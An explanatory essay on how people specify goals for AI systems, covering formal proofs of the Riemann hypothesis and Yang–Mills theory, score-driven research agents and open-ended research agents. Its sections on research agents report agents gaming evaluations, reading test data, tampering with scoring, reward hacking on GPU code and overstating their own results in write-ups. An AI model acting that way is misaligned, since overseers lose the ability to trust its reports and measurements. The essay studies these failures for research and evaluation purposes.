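Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The theorem statements had not changed, so mathematicians did not have to work out their meaning again.

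### When the library lacks the words

Related problems are much harder to state in Lean. *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures, deliberately omits the extended Riemann hypothesis. That conjecture concerns relatives of ζ that Mathlib defines only by an infinite sum. Where the sum doesn't converge, Lean returns 0, which adds zeros that the actual functions don't have. The obvious formal statement of the conjecture is therefore provably false, and an AI told to settle it could disprove it without learning anything about the real conjecture.

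The Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state. Xena also describes a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

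That is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the zeros in Fermat's Last Theorem, because a false statement has no valid proof. But as with CLEVER's faulty specifications, it does not rule out a statement that is too weak. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who hears that a paper comes with a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covers the main theorem.

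### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, announced in late October, ran into this problem of weak statements. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force. Its predictions agree well with experiments, but nobody had proved that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it does and that it has a property called a mass gap.

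"A quantum Yang–Mills theory exists" is much less precise than "ζ(*s*) = 0". Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem, from 2000, shows what somebody has to decide first:

- *What counts as a quantum field theory.* Physicists and mathematicians have proposed several lists of axioms, and a formal statement has to adopt one or write its own.
- *Where the theory applies.* It has to cover all of four-dimensional space and time, since a version on a grid of points or in a finite box would be much easier to construct.
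- *What would be too trivial.* A theory in which particles never affect one another can satisfy the axioms.
- *What makes it Yang–Mills theory.* Its quantities must correspond to those in the classical theory, and at very short distances they must behave as physicists' standard calculations predict.

The physicist David Gross chaired a panel of five experts, including Jaffe, that examined OpenAI's proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in early November that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal proof with OpenAI's informal account.

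A computer could check whether the proof was valid, so for Douglas and colleagues the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and the construction passed them, so OpenAI's system had built the right object. As with seL4, people found the mistake by comparing the specification with an independent account of what it should contain.

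The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. A proof checker cannot enforce proper credit, and few people would think to ask for it when requesting a proof.

Five leading experts took weeks to check the statement, whereas the Riemann statement was already available. Checking it was still far less work than finding the proof, which people had failed to do for decades. Delegation reduced the specification problem here but left a part that only specialists could handle.

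The mass gap was still open in late November. A theory has a mass gap if every state except empty space has more energy than empty space by at least some fixed positive amount. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to have one. Once someone has defined the theory formally, stating the mass gap takes about a line, so most of the specification work for the prize problem is in the half that OpenAI has proved.

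### Whether a proof is what mathematicians want

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But it argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that the race to solve famous problems was harming the field.

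A proof used to be a good proxy for understanding because anyone who proved a hard theorem had to understand the proof and could usually explain it. Mathematicians who asked for a proof could therefore expect an explanation too. A Lean proof with almost no comments meets the formal goal without providing that explanation. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but it leaves out some of what mathematicians hoped to gain from a proof.

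Proved theorems also have value of their own. Hales, who led the formal proof of a famous result on packing spheres, prizes mathematics for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". People can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge and Claude proved that form too, so programmers can now be certain of the test's answers without knowing anything about the proof.

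This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the medalists' complaint about understanding. The readable edition and Rubinstein's guide suggest that AI can help with understanding too, although no checker can confirm that an explanation has made anyone understand. Someone who wants to understand still has to read the explanation and judge it.

### Why the statement was so cheap

Much of the work fell to the people who built Mathlib, as it did to the experts who wrote Amphion's axioms. Hales reports that the formal proof about packing spheres took around 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. At that rate, Mathlib's 2.5 million lines would take about 100 work-years. This is a rough guide, since the two projects used different software and the Riemann statement needs only a small part of the library. Later theorem statements can reuse this work, but they also inherit any careless definitions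 they build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to extend formal mathematics, but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

The goal was also yes-or-no. Any valid proof would meet it, whether it had 17 million lines or 76,000, so nobody had to weigh speed against cost or readability in advance. The bank ordering a cash machine, by contrast, had to make many such trade-offs.

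Finally, a computer can search for a proof and check it without affecting anything else. A failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't expose a password or delete a customer's data. This still took some care, because compiling Lean code can run instructions hidden in it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine an earlier AI-written proof, he put it in an isolated environment before trying to compile it, in case the code deleted his files. The final checks of the Riemann proof used an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the checks.

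## AI research agents given a number to improve

A proof is either valid or invalid, but an AI model can always get a little better. Researchers who train models therefore rely on scores, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how many games it wins. A score is usually only a proxy measure, but a computer can calculate it without asking anyone. That is enough to automate a simple kind of research:

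1. An agent changes the code.
2. It runs an experiment.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise undoes it.
4. It goes back to the first step.

People have to choose the score and decide what stays the same from one experiment to the next. After that, the loop can run for days without them.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a small version of this loop in March 2026. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent edits a single file containing a small language model and the code that trains it. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on, so the agent runs about twelve experiments an hour.

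The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. If the model gave the next piece of text a probability of 1/8, that piece adds 3 bits to the total, because 2³ = 8. The evaluation code adds up the bits for the whole text and divides by the text's length in bytes.

Dividing by bytes matters because models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens at 3 bits each, and another splits it into 200 tokens at 3.6 bits each. The second model looks worse per token, but it needs 720 bits for the whole text instead of 750 (0.72 bits per byte instead of 0.75), so it predicts the text better. A researcher who told the agent to minimize bits per token would have led it to favor the worse model.

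Karpathy fixed all of this before the agent started:

- the training text, and the separate text for testing;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens;
- the score and the code that calculates it;
- the five-minute limit;
- the one file that the agent may edit, with a working model already in it;
- a page of instructions in English.

The agent could change anything in its file, including the model's size, its architecture and the training method.

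Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. That is more experiments than five-minute runs on one GPU would allow, so the setup presumably differed a little from the published one. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model and measured how long it took to become as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the project this code comes from, lists the time before the changes as 2.02 hours on eight GPUs. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the time afterwards as 1.80 hours, a saving of 11 percent. Karpathy gave the same 1.8 hours as the starting point for a second round, in the online discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026).

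Critics in that discussion said the agent was mostly adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which older software can do more efficiently. Karpathy replied that it did this only when it lacked more specific instructions. For the second round, he told it to look for ideas in a related project where people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent made more adjustments, but it also added new components to the model's architecture, some of which helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. So one added line of specification, in plain English, changed what kind of research the agent did, but somebody had to know where the good ideas were to write it.

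### Three scores and a goal

The point of training a GPT-2 faster is to learn things that also help with larger models, and the metric in autoresearch is several steps removed from that goal. The agent improved bits per byte after five minutes of training. Karpathy cared about how long a larger model takes to match GPT-2 on a set of tests called CORE, and a company training a frontier model would care about something else.

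These measures can disagree. Three entries on the *nanochat* leaderboard, all from before autoresearch, show how:

| Change | Hours | Bits per byte (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | 0.74504 | 0.2578 |
| More text in each training step | 2.76 | 0.74645 | 0.2602 |
| New training text | 2.02 | 0.71854 | 0.2571 |

The second entry is slightly worse than the first on bits per byte but better on CORE, and it trained faster. The runs differed in length, so this isn't quite the comparison an agent would make. Still, an agent that judged changes only by bits per byte might have discarded a change like this.

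The new training text saved 27 percent of the time, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined. The published version of autoresearch doesn't allow that change, because the training text is in a file the agent must not edit. The restriction is reasonable because experiments on different data are harder to compare. But the agent can't improve anything that a person holds constant to keep the score reliable.

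The five-minute limit creates a similar problem. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a change might make the model improve faster in the first five minutes and then stop it from getting any better. Karpathy guarded against this by testing the changes on the larger model. The 11 percent saving is much better evidence than the 20 improved scores, but it covers only one step up in size.

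METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that Karpathy's agent borrowed from. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Muon, a training method they invented, was later used in very large models such as Kimi K2, so progress on a small model can carry over. METR warns that tricks which help only at small scale probably won't. The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each alongside a person, and METR rated none of the four as a deep idea. One of the agents did find that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

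Karpathy wrote that agents could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". People then have to find a metric that is both efficient to evaluate and close to what they care about. This is hard for many goals, because the metrics that are efficient to evaluate track those goals only loosely.

### AutoTavern: 220 rules and about 21 rulings

Hearthstone Battlegrounds is an online game in which eight players buy creatures and arrange them for automatic fights until one player is left. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a team of AI agents that built a program to play it. In 20 days, the agents wrote a simulator of the game, ran about 10,000 experiments and delivered 23 versions of the program. The last versions came first in about a third of their games against people, not counting games in which the software connecting them to Battlegrounds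 failed. The program ended up among the server's top 100 players.

The human researcher had two jobs, which were to set goals and to rule on game mechanics that the data left ambiguous. Ma and Wang sorted all 418 of the human's messages by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for progress or a report | 42% | 176 |
| Set or change a goal | 24% | 100 |
| Discuss resources | 11% | 46 |
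| Approve a proposal | 8% | 33 |
| Correct an agent | 6% | 25 |
| Rule on a game mechanic | 5% | 21 |
| Report on live games | 5% | 21 |

The agents also kept a register of 220 confirmed decisions about the rules, which is an unusually complete record of specification work. Ma and Wang don't say how many of these decisions the human made. If each of the 21 or so messages about mechanics settled one rule, the human made about a tenth of them. The real share could be quite different, because one message can settle several rules, and a message mainly about something else could also settle one.

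The human's share could be small because the game already existed. Its maker, Blizzard, had decided how all 978 cards, heroes and other objects behave, and the agents could look most of this up in the game's files or in what players had written about it. When the simulator was still wrong, its errors showed up in live games. Amazon's engineers had the same advantage when they tested a new version of the Aurora database against the old one. A team inventing a new game would have to decide for itself how every object behaves.

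Goals took up about five times as many messages as rules. One change shows why the goals needed revision. The first version of the player finished in the top four in 83 percent of simulated games but won only 2 percent. By average placement, a player who always comes third is as good as one who alternates between first and fifth, though only the second ever wins. On the sixth day, the goal changed to finishing first. The human presumably asked for the change after seeing what the first goal produced, as Parnas would have expected. The final version won 41.5 percent of simulated games.

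### Scores that rose without the improvement

AutoTavern's real goal was to do well against people, but live games were slow, so the agents mostly worked with simulated ones. The tenth version won 24.2 percent of its simulated games, almost twice as many as the ninth. On the live server, its rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 in 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games, but the agents also found that the simulated test had hidden the new version's weakness in the early and middle parts of a game.

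In another case, a method that tried out moves on copies of the game seemed to raise the share of first-place finishes by 23.6 percentage points. The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the method could see which cards would turn up next. When the agents gave each copy fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared. No agent had set out to cheat, but a loop that keeps any change that raises the score will also keep changes that exploit leaked information.

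Luck can also raise a score. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect, and the score varies slightly at random from run to run. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 4 chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6. The agent would report about six improvements, however small the random variation is. Karpathy's agent found 20, and they worked on another model, so luck can't account for the whole result. But some winning changes may still be lucky, so somebody should test them again. In AutoTavern, the best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the games the agents had used to choose it and lost 0.7 points on new ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on a similar speedrun, removed the components of its best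 solution one at a time and found that some had been making it worse.

Some agents break the rules. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the published code and data from scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the main score. On 5 of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation severely. They reported only the favourable part of a test, used the test data to guide their choices, changed how the score was calculated, or entered the outputs by hand.

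Zhong and colleagues put much of the blame on the tasks. Scientific code often lacks a clear definition of the score, a fixed split between training and test data, or a complete evaluation script. Human researchers cope with these gaps because they know what the benchmark is for, but an agent that has only the score to go on can exploit any of them.

So people repaired the specifications. For each of 20 benchmarks, they reproduced the published result, fixed the data split and moved the test set to where the agent couldn't access it. Two reviewers checked the work. Some benchmarks needed a new training pipeline or new validation data. During the runs, a second agent calculated the final scores and a third looked for misconduct.

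After the repairs, the auditors flagged no runs. This is reasonably good evidence that the repairs worked, because the auditors had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, and auditors built on other companies' models agreed with them on the runs they rechecked. The agents still beat the best published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4 percent on average. Like Amphion's axioms, a repaired benchmark can be reused without repeating the work.

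Even honest agents misjudge their own work if they choose the tests. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), agents wrote programs to play several games and chose how to test them. Hidden games then gave the true score. The agents claimed more than the hidden games confirmed in 18 of the 21 final claims that Huang and Xiao could check. In 65 of 91 sessions on one game, the agent's last round of tests only repeated situations it had already used. When the researchers supplied fresh test situations partway through, the finished programs' win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher, and they did better in all nine pairs that ran to completion.

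In nearly all of these cases, a second measurement, which the agent hadn't been trying to improve, exposed the problem. Somebody has to think of that measurement and pay for it. It usually costs much less than the research, but it is specification work on top of choosing the original score.

### Can an agent change its own test?

In autoresearch, only the written instructions stop the agent from tampering with its evaluation. Low, who read the code, was surprised to find no other protection but concluded that the instructions were enough for this setup, with Claude as the agent. They may not be enough for every agent. In Huang and Xiao's study, agents read a game's source code in 30 of 292 trials despite instructions discouraging it. Reading the code gave them no measurable advantage.

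The question becomes more serious when agents improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise its score on tasks such as training a model or solving an optimization puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the code of the research agent's harness but leaves the underlying language models unchanged.

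The researchers, who work at a company called Weco AI, chose the objective. Their grade for a research agent *a* is

g(*a*) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where T is the number of tasks and each *r* is the score of the agent's final solution on data it never sees. During its work, the agent sees only a separate public score. Every agent gets the same budget for a given task, so it can't earn a better grade by spending more. The outer loop always continues from the agent with the highest grade so far.

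An agent can rewrite how it searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits, but it can't choose the tasks, the hidden data or the rule for picking the winner. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection.

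The separation wasn't perfect. One task's hidden scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and one of the rewrites added a sensible patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the code under selection could still affect how the hidden scoring ran. A rewrite that made the scoring too generous would also have raised the grade, and the selection rule would have favoured it.

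Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that the system had never used for selection. The agents had to speed up small pieces of GPU code, and the researchers then put each piece into a real training program to see whether the speedup survived. The original agent gamed the score in 55 percent of 38 cases and the final one in 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' version. The fall is encouraging, especially since nobody had asked for it, but it amounts to about nine cases, and the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites caused it.

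Schmid argues that every convincing result of this kind depends on a measure that the agent doesn't control. To go further, a system would have to make its own tests harder without making them easier to game, and Schmid knows of no public system that does this. If Schmid is right, these loops can take over much of the search for improvements, but people still have to decide what counts as an improvement.

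### Ten alignment failures that people could already measure

The same loop can work on safety. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

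This is a stronger result than a faster GPT-2 because the agents did better than specialists on problems that matter for safety. The title's limit to "well-characterized" failures is important. Before a loop can reduce sycophancy, somebody has to decide which answers are sycophantic and turn that decision into a score. The line isn't obvious, since a model that praises a mediocre poem may be flattering its author or just being kind. A model could also improve its score by learning to avoid the phrases penalized in a test while flattering people in other ways. The agents took over the search for a remedy, but the result doesn't show that they could have found and defined the ten problems themselves.

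How much this helps with alignment in general depends on how many of the important failures people can measure. People can't give an agent a score to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

### A clear goal that the agents missed

A flawed specification doesn't explain every disappointing result. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The goal was clear, and the models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Without having seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

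The models knew what they were supposed to improve but couldn't find a good enough way to do it, much as mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis but haven't proved it. More detailed instructions could therefore have helped only by giving away part of the answer. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show how much they would have invented on their own.

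The write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated the models' results. Epoch AI could easily see the exaggeration because it had a measured gain to compare with the write-ups. Without such a measurement, an expert has to read the work closely to notice it.

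## AI research agents given an open question

Many research questions come without a score, and part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. They took each question from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote their own papers, but researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

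### Two briefs and two rejections

The first question was about *personas*, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. It asked whether researchers can break personas down into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The brief explained what was wrong with existing methods and asked for three things:

- a way to shift a chosen behaviour by changing the weights;
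- evidence on whether such shifts are independent and can be combined;
- at least one test of whether they affect a behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

The second question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The task was to devise an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change harmlessly. It had to work without the right answers for the new data. The solution was also supposed to depend on something particular to these models, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on other kinds of model.

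The papers' authors wrote these questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had GPU time, internet access and $3,000 to spend on the model. It had five days, later extended to six, to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, and it had to get reviews from other AI systems along the way. It had to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough.

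People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable final draft. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments on their own. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and 9 of them had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper 2 out of 6. The agent had picked five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a good reason. It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mostly by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Africa also couldn't see what the method was useful for.

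Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead closely resembled published methods. It also used only the model's predictions, so it didn't meet the brief's request for something particular to TabPFN.

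Africa added, in a comment not meant for the formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Part of the point was to create a space of traits that people could search when training future personas. The brief didn't mention this, so the agent could attempt all three things on the list and still miss it. But explaining the purpose more fully would not have been enough to fix the paper, because most of Africa's criticisms were about weak evidence.

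### Would a better brief have helped?

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and identified five causes of failure.

Both agents showed poor judgment about what makes research worth publishing. They rejected promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. The brief could have required an established list of traits, or data that had changed naturally. But to prevent every such shortcut, whoever wrote the brief would have had to foresee them all, which would have meant designing most of the experiments.

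The agents' AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and one also called the traits "hand-picked". But the agents gave similar weight to the serious and minor problems in these reviews. This failure comes closest to the specification problem, because a researcher can tell which objections are fatal to a paper but would find it hard to write down a general rule for doing so.

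*A lack of creative solutions.* Both human reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When those hypotheses failed, the agents added caveats or claimed less. In Africa's words, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". Putting the next idea in the brief would answer part of the question the agents were given.

The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, then stuck to its negative conclusion even though it had more than 100 hours left. It could have started fresh agents that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but it rarely did. The brief may have made this worse by demanding a paper without giving the agent the option to report that it had found no answer. Permission to stop might have led to a more honest ending, but not to a working alarm.

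Kirgis and colleagues added the 48-hour rule to try to improve the brief, because agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too soon. The personas agent then planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

The agents used time and money poorly. Both could check their budgets at any moment, yet they spent less than half the money. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. The agents had the same information but erred in opposite directions, so the wording of the brief is unlikely to be the main problem.

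The agents forgot some of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS could have rejected them without a review. Only one agent used the paid reviewing tool that both had been told to use. The agents could have forgotten additional instructions too, so a program that counts the pages would work better.

Most of the causes are therefore limits of the agents, though they overlap with the first cause. An agent that can't tell a weak result from a strong one has little reason to start again or use the rest of its budget, so better judgment might have prevented several of the failures.

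The evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Nobody tested how human researchers from outside the two projects would have done with the same briefs and six days.

Newer models may do better, but there is little sign yet that they have closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

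### Research requests with the details removed

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had long, careful briefs. People who use *deep research agents*, which search the web and write reports with citations, often give them much less detail. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three junior researchers to use such an agent in their own work for two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, the researchers reworded the request until they were satisfied.

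This produced 203 pairs of first and final requests. In 176 of them, the final request contained information that the first had lacked:

- 45 percent of these first requests lacked limits on scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37 percent lacked a precise technical term.
- 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

The researchers may have known some of these details from the start and assumed the agent would infer them. They may have discovered others only by reading an answer they didn't want, much as Parnas's clients needed a working system to react to.

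Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from requests in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. One request was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. With the tonsillectomy left out, the agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood. Its score on the original request's criteria fell from 83 to 42 percent.

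The effect was largest on a benchmark called ResearchQA. The last three columns show what the agents did when all three kinds of detail were missing:

| Agent | Score with full request | Score with details removed | Asked a question | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79% | 29% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% | 22% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
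| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 33% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26 to 53 percent. The agents mostly searched more widely instead of asking for clarification, and they took more of their search terms from what they had learned in training. Stating an assumption didn't reliably help either. Scores often fell more for reports that stated one, perhaps because agents noticed the ambiguity only when it was severe.

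Some of this loss was inevitable, because nobody could have guessed every missing detail, and a report can answer the shortened request well while failing the original criteria. Two of the three agents were also fairly small models. More worryingly, the share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not fall significantly, so a reader who checks the sources may find nothing wrong with a report that answers a different question.

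### When experts disagree about good research

Wen and colleagues could restore the missing details because they had the full requests, but nobody has a full statement of what makes a research idea good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree about this and tested whether AI models can predict the experts' choices.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, based on questions drawn mostly from real proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

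Before the discussions, when two researchers from different pairs compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68 percent where a researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimated that another expert would agree 77 percent of the time.

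Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choices on 60 percent of the pairs, the most of any AI model. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will often score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models mean little. But the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this kind of judgment doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other things.

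Some of the models' errors came from taking the written question too literally. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77 percent would make *p* about 0.87, while the initial agreement of 53 percent would make it only about 0.62. So even if there is always a right answer, an expert would miss it about one time in eight on pairs chosen for their clarity, and much more often on ordinary ones.

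Disagreements about research proposals may not always have a right answer. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and found that 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, which further research could settle. But 21 percent arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

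The experts could consult written criteria throughout, but these still left a lot of room for disagreement. So even the people who would have to specify good research don't have a complete specification of it. This also makes it hard to delegate to another person, since a researcher who asks a colleague to choose a project may well get one the researcher wouldn't have chosen.

The scores may also understate what either side could do with more time. Before the discussions, researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

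### Can AI learn research judgment from examples?

Experts can apply standards they can't state, so one reply is that AI could learn those standards from enough examples of their choices. Language models learned to write without anyone first writing out a full definition of a good sentence.

Baig and colleagues tried a simple version of this by showing models examples of the researchers' preferences along with the scoring criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 48 to 54 percent and Kimi K3's from 59 to 66 percent, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 51 to 41 percent. Given the small number of pairs, these changes could be partly luck. The models' explanations suggest they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. As with the list examples in Hocquette and colleagues' study, a rule can fit the examples without being the one the teacher intended.

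Reading examples in a prompt is a weak test, because training on thousands of them might work much better. But good examples take a lot of time to produce. Going by the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the scoring and discussions took about 90 researcher-hours and yielded 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. Ten thousand pairs of the same quality would take one person about five years of full-time work. Less selective data would take less time to collect, but the experts agreed on it much less often. Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences to teach where the experts want different things.

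The published literature is a much larger record of researchers' choices. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models picked up the fields' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. In a blinded expert review, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so the models weren't simply finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

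Another option is to replace expert judgment with something easier to count. *TastyBench* measures research taste by how well a model predicts how quickly papers attract citations. Frontier models did badly at this, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy. A model trained on them could learn which research is fashionable rather than what is worth knowing.

AI reviewers could also provide a training signal, if they can recognise good research better than they can produce it. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

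AI depends less on expert examples where results can show who was right. A model can then learn from the results instead of copying experts, so it may surpass them. For instance, the agents at Anthropic whose methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers were working on failures that people could already measure. But the personas agent could not have learned from any measurement of that kind why anyone wanted a space of traits.

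## The proposal to delegate alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want. A leading proposal for keeping future systems safe is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, which would then help align systems more capable than themselves. People who delegate this research are asking for help with the specification problem itself, so they have no finished specification to check the answer against.

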